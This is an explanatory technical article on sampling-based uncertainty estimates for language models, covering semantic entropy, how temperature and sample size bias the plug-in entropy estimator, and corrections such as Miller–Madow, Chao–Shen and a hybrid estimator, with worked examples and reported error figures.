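# How decoding settings and sample size distort sampling-based uncertainty estimates for language models

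## What is a sampling-based uncertainty estimate?

A large language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the text alone is a poor guide to how far to trust it. One common remedy is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. If ten answers all name the same city, the model puts most of its probability on that city, which is not the case if they name six different cities. A sampling-based uncertainty estimate is a score that measures how much the answers to one prompt disagree. The method requires no extra training, and in its simplest form it requires only the model's text output, so it also works on commercial systems that hide their internal probabilities.

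The score depends on the model, the question, and two choices the researcher makes: how many answers to draw for each prompt (N) and how to turn the model's probabilities into text (the decoding settings). Many studies take both choices from earlier work.

### From token probabilities to answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a number $z_i$, the logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

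$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. Setting T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, lower values sharpen them, and higher values flatten them. Dividing by T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 move to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at T = 2.

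Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the draw and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. Greedy decoding, the limit as T approaches zero, always takes the most likely token. It returns the same answer every time, so there is no variation between answers to measure.

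The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. A prompt and a set of decoding settings therefore define a probability distribution over all possible answers, and each sampled answer is one draw from it. Changing the settings changes the distribution. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) write in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that choosing a temperature "effectively means that a different language model is used". The true value an uncertainty estimate is meant to approximate, called its target quantity, is thus defined only when the decoding settings are specified.

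### Entropy and a running example

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ it is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

The term $-\ln p_k$ is the surprise at seeing outcome $k$, and entropy is the average surprise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one outcome has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ outcomes are equally likely.

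Consider a question to which a model, at T = 1 and without truncation, gives answers with five possible meanings:

| Meaning | Probability | Contribution to entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| E | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.15 |

The true entropy is 1.15 nats, compared with a maximum of 1.61 if all five meanings were equally likely. D and E together hold 9% of the probability but contribute almost a quarter of the entropy, and a small sample is most likely to miss these two meanings.

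### Semantic entropy

Nobody can fill in such a table directly for a real model, because there are too many possible texts to list and many of them mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates the problem of shared meaning with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94 nats, although the model now puts 0.9 on a single meaning. Adding up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning before computing the entropy gives 0.33 nats. The paper calls the entropy of this distribution over meanings semantic entropy.

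The procedure first samples N answers to the prompt. A second model then clusters the answers by meaning using two-way entailment: two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. The algorithm compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster and opens a new cluster if none matches. Finally, it computes the entropy over the clusters.

Kuhn and colleagues sorted the samples with DeBERTa-large, a relatively small language model trained to recognise entailment. They labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two question sets and found that the model was right about 93% of the time on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and about 95% on CoQA (questions about a supplied passage). *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) mostly used GPT-3.5 instead. Some errors remain. In one of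 that paper's examples, the algorithm put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different clusters, which raised the uncertainty estimate even though the answers did not conflict.

The simplest way to finish the calculation is discrete semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced for models that do not reveal their probabilities. If $n_k$ of the N answers fall into cluster $k$,

$$\hat H_{\text{discrete}} = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} \ln \frac{n_k}{N}$$

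Statisticians call this a plug-in estimator because it puts observed frequencies into the entropy formula as if they were the true probabilities. Suppose ten answers to the running example are six A, two B, one C and one D. The estimate is then 1.09 nats. E did not appear in the sample, so it adds nothing to the estimate. On average, small samples underestimate the true entropy in this way.

Where the model does reveal its probabilities, the probability-weighted version uses them in place of the counts:

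$$\hat P(C_k) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_k} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)}, \qquad \hat H_{\text{weighted}} = -\sum_k \hat P(C_k) \ln \hat P(C_k)$$

The sums run over the sampled answers $s$ to the prompt $x$. Farquhar and colleagues also length-normalise $p(s \mid x)$ by averaging the log-probability per token, so that long answers do not get very small weights. They concede that this has little theoretical backing.

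Counting repeated answers separately in this formula can distort the estimate. If every meaning in the running example had exactly one wording, summing over all ten draws would weight A both for its probability and for its six appearances, giving an estimate of 0.50 nats. Counting each distinct wording once would give 1.02 nats.

The 2023 paper used a different formula, a plain average of $-\ln p(C_k \mid x)$ over the distinct clusters, and described it as unbiased. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) called that estimator improper, and the running example supports the criticism. With the exact probabilities and all five meanings present, the average is 2.11 nats, which exceeds the maximum entropy for five meanings ($\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats), because each cluster counts equally, however rare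 it is. The Oxford group behind both semantic entropy papers dropped the formula in 2024. Its blog post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (OATML, 2024), reports that the new version gave "much better results" but maintains that the two should have the same expected value. An average over all the sampled answers would approach the entropy, since common meanings would count more often, but the 2023 formula averages over distinct clusters.

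### Other scores from the same answers

Entropy is one way to summarise the sampled answers. A cruder one is the number of clusters, which is four in the sample above. A third is the agreement rate, the share of answers in the largest cluster, which is 0.6 in that sample and rises as uncertainty falls.

Similarity-based scores measure how alike the answers are without hard clustering, which assigns each answer to exactly one cluster. Lexical similarity averages the overlap in wording between every pair of answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes and builds on a more elaborate score, which treats the answers as points in a network and weights each link by the probability that the two answers entail each other. The eigenvalues of a matrix describing the network give a kind of cluster count, which is a whole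 number when the groups are cleanly separated and fractional when answers partly overlap in meaning. Herbold and Lemmerich recommend hard clustering for tasks with well-separated answers, and similarity scores for essays or summaries, where meanings differ by degrees.

Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate a language model's uncertainty. *GUT* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with 45 others, many of them computed from the same kind of repeated sampling.

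### Where the usual settings come from

A typical study draws five to ten answers per prompt at a temperature near 1. It then generates one more answer at a low temperature, often 0.1, to represent the model's best guess, and grades that answer as right or wrong.

| Study | Answers per prompt | Settings for those answers | Graded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | 10 | T = 0.5 | Beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once |
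| Farquhar and colleagues | 10 | T = 1, top-p 0.9, top-k 50 | T = 0.1 |
| McCabe and colleagues | 10 | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
| Liang and colleagues | 10 | T = 1, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | T = 0.7, same truncation |

The figure of ten goes back at least to an experiment by Kuhn and colleagues, who sampled up to 20 answers per question on CoQA. They used three sizes of OPT, an openly available model from before the chatbot era, and found that sampling more than ten answers did not significantly improve how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones. A score can separate them well and still be far from the true entropy, so the experiment does not establish that ten answers are enough to estimate entropy.

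The computation required also keeps sample sizes small. Aichberger and colleagues note that sample sizes are usually in the low double digits because generation takes a lot of computation, and that only studies with large computing resources use a few hundred. The number of comparisons between answers can also grow with the square of the sample size. OATML says "5 or so is plenty" and estimates the total computation at roughly ten times that of a single answer.

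In 2023 Kuhn and colleagues tested several temperatures and found that 0.5 best separated correct from incorrect answers on both TriviaQA and CoQA. Higher temperatures made the answers more varied, which helps to reveal alternative meanings, but less accurate. At T = 1.5 many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and the entailment model correctly identified whether answers had the same meaning in only 61% of the cases they checked. They warned that sampling choices could have "a significant impact" and criticised earlier work for using T = 1.

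A year later, in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues, including the whole 2023 team, sampled at T = 1 with truncation. Their description of the method doesn't compare temperatures. They write only that they did not find the method "particularly sensitive to details of the sampling scheme", and they refer to a supplementary analysis for the choice of ten answers. Both findings could be true, since the 2023 experiments used models without instruction tuning and the 2024 ones used models tuned for instructions or conversation. But a reader who adopts T = 1 from the *Nature* paper is using a setting that the same group had measured as second-best on other models.

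Later studies did take it. McCabe and colleagues explain their two temperatures by citing prior work, including the *Nature* paper. Liang and colleagues took T = 1 and ten answers from LM-Polygraph, a software library of uncertainty methods, to keep their comparison fair. They took their truncation settings from the developer of the model they tested. For their own score, they varied the temperature and the number of answers, and recommended T = 1 and nine answers. This result supports the defaults for their method on their models, but is weaker evidence about the other 45.

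Grading a separate answer also creates a mismatch, because the score measures the spread of answers sampled at one decoding setting, while the graded answer is sampled at another. In the running example, a nearly greedy answer would probably be A, whatever the ten samples were.

### Judging a score: AUROC and calibration

Most studies judge an uncertainty score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. (Kuhn and colleagues state the definition in reverse, evidently by mistake.) Suppose three wrong answers score 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3, and two right ones score 0.5 and 0. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

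Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, against 0.69 for entropy over wordings. In the 2023 experiments, the cluster count came close to semantic entropy on TriviaQA (0.79 against 0.83) but trailed it further on CoQA (0.66 against 0.77). These figures may not hold for other tasks. Liang and colleagues measured 0.53 for semantic entropy, which is close to guessing, when one small model wrote worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems instead of short answers.

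AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling or halving every score leaves it unchanged. Calibration, by contrast, requires stated confidence to match actual accuracy, so about 80% of the answers a system gives with 80% confidence should be correct. An entropy of 1.15 nats is not a probability and cannot be calibrated until it is mapped to one. An agreement rate of 0.6, however, can be used directly as a stated confidence, although it may be poorly calibrated.

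Kuhn and colleagues argued that calibration measures are poorly suited to free-form answers because they require the total probability of every possible wording of the correct answer. Much of the field followed them and relied on AUROC. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) object that this neglects calibration, which they consider half the problem, and they particularly criticize the habit of fixing one temperature in advance.

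### What the scores are for

The most direct use is abstention, where the system declines to answer when the score is high. Farquhar and colleagues evaluate this by removing the most uncertain questions and measuring accuracy on the rest at every cut-off. They also propose warning users that an answer is unreliable, or adding a search for supporting documents. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as a possible "safety gate" in clinical workflows. Such a gate could hold back an uncertain answer and pass the case to a clinician.

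All of these uses need a threshold, so the value of the score matters as well as its rank. A system that abstains when the estimated entropy is above 1 nat should abstain on the running example, whose true entropy is 1.15 nats. If ten sampled answers split six, two, one and one, the estimate is 1.09 and the system abstains, but if they split seven, two and one, the estimate is 0.80 and the system answers.

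## Why does a small sample make a model look more certain than it is?

The plug-in estimate for the running example depends on how the ten answers happen to split. Averaging the estimates from thousands of sets of ten answers would even out this random variation, but the average would be 0.93 nats, below the true entropy of 1.15. With sets of five answers, it would be 0.76. The estimator's bias is its average estimate minus the true entropy, so here it is about −0.22 nats at N = 10 and −0.39 at N = 5.

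Anyone who counts categories in a small sample has this problem, and much of the theory comes from ecologists counting species and neuroscientists counting patterns of nerve impulses. Applied to language models, the theory assumes that the answers are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which holds when the same prompt is sampled repeatedly at the same decoding settings. It also assumes that the answers are correctly clustered by meaning.

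### Why the errors do not cancel

A meaning with probability p contributes −p ln p to the entropy. This contribution rises steeply from zero at p = 0, peaks at about p = 0.37 and falls back to zero at p = 1. The curve is concave, meaning that it bends downward everywhere.

Meaning E has probability 0.04, and its true contribution to the entropy is 0.129 nats. In 66% of ten-answer samples, E does not appear and contributes nothing. In 28% it appears once, so its observed frequency is 0.1 and its contribution is 0.230 nats, which is too high. In another 5% it appears twice and contributes 0.322 nats. Across samples, the observed frequency averages 0.04, the true probability, but the contribution averages only 0.083 nats, because the overestimates when E appears are too small to offset the zeros when it doesn't.

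This holds for any concave function: the average of its values is at most its value at the average, a result known as Jensen's inequality. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, apply it to the plug-in estimator in a few lines. Write $f(x) = -x \ln x$ and let $\hat p_k$ be the observed frequency of meaning k. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H] = \sum_k \mathbb{E}[f(\hat p_k)] \le \sum_k f(\mathbb{E}[\hat p_k]) = \sum_k f(p_k) = H$$

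The bias is therefore never positive, whatever the model, prompt or number of answers, and it is zero only when the model's answers always have the same meaning. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, also proves that the bias otherwise shrinks with each extra answer.

The expected estimate can be calculated exactly when the probabilities are known. The number of times a meaning appears in N answers follows a binomial distribution, and expected values add up even though the counts depend on one another. Paninski's formula is

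$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H] = \sum_k \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(-\frac{j}{N}\ln\frac{j}{N}\right)\binom{N}{j}p_k^{\,j}(1-p_k)^{N-j}$$

For the running example at N = 10, it gives:

| Meaning | True contribution (nats) | Chance of not appearing | Average estimated contribution | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.60) | 0.306 | 0.01% | 0.285 | 0.021 |
| B (0.20) | 0.322 | 11% | 0.275 | 0.047 |
| C (0.11) | 0.243 | 31% | 0.190 | 0.053 |
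| D (0.05) | 0.150 | 60% | 0.101 | 0.049 |
| E (0.04) | 0.129 | 66% | 0.083 | 0.046 |
| Total | 1.150 | | 0.934 | 0.216 |

D and E together account for 44% of the shortfall, and A for only a tenth of it.

### The first-order formula

The exact calculation needs the true probabilities, which nobody has for a real prompt. There is a well-known approximation that needs only the number of meanings, K. Its derivation begins by splitting the plug-in estimate into two parts:

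$$\hat H = -\sum_k \hat p_k \ln p_k \; - \; \sum_k \hat p_k \ln \frac{\hat p_k}{p_k}$$

The first sum is the average surprise of the sampled answers, measured with the true probabilities. Its expected value is the true entropy, because the observed frequencies are correct on average. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The bias is minus the expected value of this divergence.

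When the mismatch is small, the divergence is close to $\sum_k (\hat p_k - p_k)^2 / (2p_k)$. The squared error of an observed frequency averages $p_k(1-p_k)/N$. Substituting this cancels the $p_k$ in the denominator and leaves

$$\text{bias} \approx -\sum_k \frac{1-p_k}{2N} = -\frac{K-1}{2N}$$

George Miller published this result in 1955, and Basharin derived the matching formula for the variance in 1959. Adding the missing amount back to the estimate gives the Miller–Madow correction. Each meaning lowers the estimate by $(1-p_k)/(2N)$ nats, so a rare meaning lowers it slightly more than a common one does, although the rare meaning contributes much less to the true entropy.

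For the running example, K = 5 and the formula predicts a bias of −0.40 at N = 5 and −0.20 at N = 10. The exact values are −0.39 and −0.22. That is surprisingly good, and partly a matter of luck. Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, give the next term of the expansion:

$$\frac{1}{12N^2}\left(1 - \sum_k \frac{1}{p_k}\right)$$

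An extra term ought to improve the approximation. At small N it makes it worse:

| Answers per prompt | Exact average estimate | First-order prediction | With the second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

The problem is the sum of 1/p, which rare meanings dominate. In the running example the sum is 60.8, and D and E contribute 45 of that. Paninski proves that the first-order formula becomes accurate as N times the smallest probability grows large, which means that even the rarest meaning must appear many times on average. At N = 10, E appears 0.4 times on average, and raising that average to five would take 125 answers.

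The formula for the bias depends on the number of meanings, K, but not on how rare they are, so it overstates the effect of very rare ones. Suppose the model had a sixth meaning with a probability of one in a million. K would rise from 5 to 6, and at N = 10 the predicted bias would grow by 0.05 nats. But this meaning contributes only about 0.00001 nats to the true entropy, so missing it can hardly affect the estimate.

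Paninski also derives a loose limit that needs no such condition. For any sample size N and any set of K probabilities, the size of the bias never exceeds ln(1 + (K − 1)/N). In the running example, this limit is 0.59 nats at N = 5 and 0.34 nats at N = 10.

### The bias differs from prompt to prompt

The bias varies between prompts because it depends on how many meanings a prompt has and how rare they are. This matters when comparing prompts, since a bias that lowered every score by the same amount would leave their order, and so the AUROC, unchanged. The table compares four prompts at N = 10, all calculated exactly except for the last column.

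| Prompt | True entropy | Average estimate | Bias | First-order bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two meanings at 0.5 each | 0.69 | 0.64 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Three equally likely meanings | 1.10 | 0.99 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Running example | 1.15 | 0.93 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| One meaning at 0.80, twenty at 0.01 each | 1.10 | 0.62 | −0.48 | −1.00 |

The running example has a higher true entropy than the prompt with three equal meanings, but a lower average estimate. The last prompt has a true entropy well above that of the two-way split, but its average estimate is slightly lower. Small samples can therefore rank two prompts in the wrong order even when each prompt's estimate is averaged over many such samples, and adding a constant to every score can't correct the ranking.

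The last row also shows the first-order formula failing badly. It predicts an average estimate of 0.10 nats, when the real one is 0.62.

McCabe and colleagues measured plug-in estimates from language models and found them too low at the usual sample sizes. They assume that meanings follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on. As a rough guide, if the answers to a prompt can have more than four meanings under this assumption, a sample of ten should miss at least one of them on average.

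### A ceiling and a coarse scale

The plug-in entropy estimate cannot exceed ln N, the value it takes when all N answers have different meanings. This limit is 1.61 nats at N = 5 and 2.30 at N = 10. If a prompt's possible answers have 50 equally likely meanings, the true entropy is 3.91 nats, but an estimate from ten answers can be at most 2.30. A system that abstains when the estimate exceeds 2.5 nats would therefore never abstain if it drew ten answers.

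The scale below the ceiling is also coarse. The estimate depends only on the sizes of the clusters, so it can take no more values than there are combinations of group sizes that add up to N answers. Five answers allow seven combinations. The table gives the estimate for each, and the chance of getting it from the running example.

| Split of five answers | Estimate (nats) | Chance |
|---|---|---|
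| 5 | 0 | 7.8% |
| 4 + 1 | 0.50 | 26.6% |
| 3 + 2 | 0.67 | 15.8% |
| 3 + 1 + 1 | 0.95 | 25.1% |
| 2 + 2 + 1 | 1.05 | 15.5% |
| 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1.33 | 8.8% |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1.61 | 0.3% |

Only the last two splits give an estimate above the true value of 1.15 nats, and together they occur 9% of the time. A system that abstains above 1 nat should abstain on this prompt, but with five answers it would do so only about a quarter of the time. Moving the threshold to 0.96 or 1.04 would not change that rate, because no possible estimate lies between 0.95 and 1.05.

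Ten answers can split in 42 ways, but three pairs of splits tie, so there are only 39 different estimates. The split of six, two, one and one used earlier has the same estimate as a split of four, three and three, 1.09 nats, even though the first looks like one favoured answer with a few stragglers and the second like a contest between three answers.

### Missing mass

The missing mass of a sample is the total probability of the meanings that did not appear in it. It is also the chance that the next answer will have a new meaning. Its expected value is

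$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^N$$

since a meaning with probability $p_k$ is absent from all N answers with probability $(1-p_k)^N$. In the running example, the missing mass averages 0.20 at N = 5 and 0.11 at N = 10. So after ten answers, there is still on average one chance in nine that the eleventh will say something new.

Meanings that don't appear in a sample can contribute a good deal of entropy even when their combined probability is small, because −p ln p is steepest near zero. A meaning with probability 0.01 contributes 0.046 nats, more than four times its probability. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (Bastos and Montalvão, 2025) reports a simulation that drew 1,000 samples from a distribution over 1,000 outcomes with an entropy of 4.37 nats. Only 141 outcomes appeared. The other 859 had a combined probability of less than 5%, but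 they caused most of the plug-in estimator's negative bias.

The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the total probability of the meanings that have not yet appeared. It divides the number of singletons (meanings that appeared exactly once) by N, the number of sampled answers. We can see why this works by setting aside one of the ten answers. If its meaning does not appear among the other nine, it would have been a new meaning after nine draws. Repeating this for each answer gives the share that would have been new, which is the number of singletons divided by ten.

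So the method actually estimates the missing mass after N − 1 answers, which is slightly larger than the missing mass after N. In the running example, the Good–Turing estimate at N = 10 averages 0.125, while the actual missing mass averages 0.112. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) cites a proof that this bias is at most 1/N.

The Good–Turing estimate is accurate on average, but a single estimate can be far off. The split of six, two, one and one has two singletons, so the estimate is 0.2. Only E is absent from that sample, so the true missing mass is 0.04. McCabe and Huang also cite a worst-case mean squared error of at least about 0.61/N for large N. If that held at ten answers, the typical error in the worst case would be about 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate also fails at both extremes. A sample with no singletons gives an estimate of 0, and a sample in which all ten answers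 differ gives an estimate of 1, which leaves no probability for the ten meanings already seen.

Knowing the missing mass exactly is not enough to calculate the entropy, which also depends on how many meanings share that mass. If a single meaning holds the missing 0.04, it contributes 0.13 nats. Ten equally likely meanings would contribute 0.22, and a hundred would contribute 0.31. The sample contains no direct evidence of how many unseen meanings there are.

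### Random error

The bias describes the average over many samples, but a study usually has only one sample per prompt. In the running example, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.34 nats at N = 5 and 0.28 at N = 10. With ten answers, random variation therefore contributes slightly more than bias to the error in a single estimate. The split of six, two, one and one gave an estimate of 1.09, which was closer to the true value than average.

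Averaging over more prompts reduces the random error but not the bias. If a study includes 400 prompts like the running example, with ten answers each, the random errors mostly cancel and the standard error of the mean falls to 0.014 nats. The bias is still −0.22 nats, more than fifteen times as large. Only more answers per prompt or a better estimator can reduce it.

The balance between bias and variance also changes with the number of meanings. Paninski shows that the plug-in estimator typically has a small variance and a large bias until the number of samples, N, is much larger than the number of possible outcomes, K. He illustrates this with 500 equally likely outcomes, whose entropy is 6.21 nats. Ten draws are all different about 91% of the time, and the estimate is then exactly ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Repeating the experiment would therefore give almost identical estimates, all nearly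 4 nats too low.

This makes ordinary error bars misleading, because they measure how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, not how far the estimates fall below the truth on average. Resampling from the observed answers doesn't help, because a meaning absent from the original sample is absent from every resample. Paninski warns that many published error bars in neuroscience were probably too small because they left out this bias, and he recommends adding a term for it to their width. He also asks authors to report the number of samples and the number of possible outcomes, though the second number is usually unknown for a language model's answers.

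### What any estimator can achieve

The plug-in estimator is the simplest choice. Better ones exist, but Paninski gives a short proof that no estimator is unbiased for every distribution. An estimator assigns a number to every possible sample, and its expected value is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its sample. The probability of a sample of N independent answers is a product of N of the $p_k$, so the expected value is always a polynomial in the $p_k$. Entropy contains a logarithm and is not a polynomial, so the expected value can equal the entropy for some distributions but not for all.

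Estimators with very little bias are still possible. Paninski shows that one can choose the weights so that the worst-case bias falls roughly as K/N² instead of K/N, but these weights are large and alternate in sign, which makes the variance very large.

Suppose there are K possible meanings and an estimator never reports more than the maximum entropy, ln K. He also shows that if the estimator must never understate the entropy on average, it has to report ln K for every sample. When all K meanings are equally likely, the true entropy is ln K, so the average can be that high only if every possible sample gets the maximum score. Such an estimator would be useless because it would give the same score whatever the model's answers were.

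How many answers would be enough? Archer, Park and Pillow (2013), in *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions*, point out that entropy is much easier to estimate than the full distribution, since it is a single number. In many cases an estimator can get it right with fewer samples than there are outcomes. Wu and Yang work out how far this can go in the worst case. They look for the estimator whose largest mean squared error, over all distributions with K outcomes, is as small as possible. Up to constant factors, that error and the plug-in estimator's are

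$$\text{best possible: } \left(\frac{K}{N\ln K}\right)^2 + \frac{(\ln K)^2}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{plug-in: } \left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2 + \frac{(\ln K)^2}{N}$$

In each case the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. For the worst-case error to vanish as K increases, the number of answers must grow faster than K with the plug-in estimator, but it need only grow faster than K/ln K with the best estimator.

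The plug-in estimator underestimates entropy even when the number of sampled answers equals the number of possible meanings. With ten equally likely meanings and ten answers, its bias is −0.53 nats. With a thousand of each, the bias is about −0.57 nats, and Paninski's analysis shows that it stays near that value however large both numbers become, as long as they remain equal.

The best estimator reduces bias by a factor of about ln K, which is roughly 3 for 20 meanings and 7 for 1,000. This helps, but not enough to make a very small sample reliable. The sample size it needs scales with K/ln K, which is about 145 for 1,000 meanings. The theory leaves out constant factors, so 145 is not a recommended sample size, but ten answers fall far short of that scale. These figures also describe worst cases. Estimation can be much easier when the model strongly favours a few meanings, as in the running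 example.

An open-ended prompt may have no clear limit on the number of meanings, in which case even these guarantees no longer hold. Paninski cites a theorem by Antos and Kontoyiannis (2001) for distributions with infinitely many outcomes. For any estimator and any rate of improvement, however slow, there is a distribution with finite entropy for which the error shrinks more slowly than that rate as the sample grows.

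## Can a better estimator recover the missing entropy?

Better estimators recover part of the missing entropy on average, but they rely on guesses about meanings that the sample does not contain. For a single prompt, the corrected estimate can be further from the true entropy than the uncorrected one.

### The Chao–Shen estimator

Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen published a widely used correction in 2003. It first shrinks the observed frequencies to leave room for meanings that did not appear. The shrinking factor is the coverage, which is one minus the missing mass. The Good–Turing method estimates it as $\hat C = 1 - f_1/N$, where $f_1$ is the number of singletons. The estimator then divides each meaning's contribution by the chance that a meaning with that probability would appear in the sample at all:

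$$\hat H_{\text{CS}} = -\sum_{k} \frac{\hat C \hat p_k \ln (\hat C \hat p_k)}{1 - (1 - \hat C \hat p_k)^N}$$

The division compensates for the samples in which a meaning is absent. In the running example, meaning E contributes 0.129 nats to the true entropy but appears in only 34% of ten-answer samples. If the estimator counts 0.129/0.335 = 0.384 nats for E in each of those samples, E's average contribution over all samples is correct. The correction would be exact on average if the true probabilities were known, but the estimator has to use the shrunken frequencies instead.

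The sample of six A, two B, one C and one D has two singletons, so the estimated coverage is 0.8.

| Meaning | Observed frequency | After shrinking | Chance of appearing | Corrected contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.48 | 99.9% | 0.353 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.16 | 82.5% | 0.355 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.08 | 56.6% | 0.357 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.08 | 56.6% | 0.357 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.80 | | 1.42 |

The true entropy is 1.15 nats, so the plug-in estimate of 1.09 is 0.06 too low and the Chao–Shen estimate is 0.27 too high. The correction assumes a typical sample, but this one was unusually complete. Ten answers include 3.3 of the five meanings on average, and these ten included four. When the ten answers split seven, two and one, Chao–Shen does better, raising the estimate from 0.80 to 1.00.

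The four contributions in the table are almost equal because, with ten answers, any meaning with a shrunken frequency between 0.08 and 0.5 contributes about 0.35 to 0.37 nats. Unless one meaning dominates, the Chao–Shen estimate at N = 10 is therefore roughly the number of clusters times a constant.

| Split of ten answers | Plug-in (nats) | Chao–Shen (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 + 1 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
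| 7 + 3 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 7 + 2 + 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 6 + 2 + 1 + 1 | 1.09 | 1.42 |
| One pair and eight singletons | 2.16 | 3.81 |
| Ten singletons | 2.30 | Undefined |

The size of the correction depends heavily on the number of singletons. If ten answers split seven to three, there are none, so the estimate hardly changes. If all ten answers differ, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so it fails on the prompts where the model looks most uncertain.

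### The hybrid estimator

McCabe and colleagues designed their hybrid estimator to fix both weaknesses. It first estimates how many meanings the model could give in total, using the larger of two numbers. One is the Good–Turing estimate, $kN/(N - f_1)$, where k is the number of meanings in the sample. For the split of six, two, one and one, this is five. The other is the fractional cluster count from the eigenvalues of the similarity network, which is used alone if every answer is a singleton. Dividing k by the estimated total gives a new coverage, which replaces $\hat C$ in the Chao–Shen formula.

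The hybrid differs from Chao–Shen only when the eigenvalue count is larger than the Good–Turing number. Otherwise the coverage is unchanged and the two estimates are identical. Suppose ten answers split seven and three, but the answers within each group match imperfectly, so the eigenvalue count is 2.5. The coverage then falls from 1 to 0.8, and the entropy estimate rises from 0.62 to 0.69.

This rise has little to do with unseen meanings, since the eigenvalue count measures only how much the sampled answers overlap. The count can't exceed the number of answers, so for ten singletons the hybrid estimates at most ten possible meanings, all of them already in the sample. It gives about 3.54 nats if the ten answers are clearly distinct but 3.81 if two of them agree, so a little agreement can raise the score.

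### Testing the corrections on language models

McCabe and colleagues tested the three estimators on five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. The questions came from HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0, the biomedical set BioASQ, and POTATO, a set of 131 questions they wrote themselves. Every POTATO question has several correct answers, and the question that asks for a piece by Beethoven has hundreds. They sampled at T = 1 without truncation and compared estimates from ten answers with a reference value from 100. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged here over the five models.

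| Question set | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the hybrid had the lowest error and Chao–Shen beat the plug-in. For Gemma-3, the largest model, the squared errors on BioASQ were 1.79 for the plug-in, 1.10 for Chao–Shen and 0.69 for the hybrid. If the entropies use natural logarithms, the square roots give a typical error of 1.34 nats for the plug-in and 0.83 for the hybrid. This is an improvement, but 0.83 nats is still large for a system that abstains when estimated entropy exceeds 1 nat.

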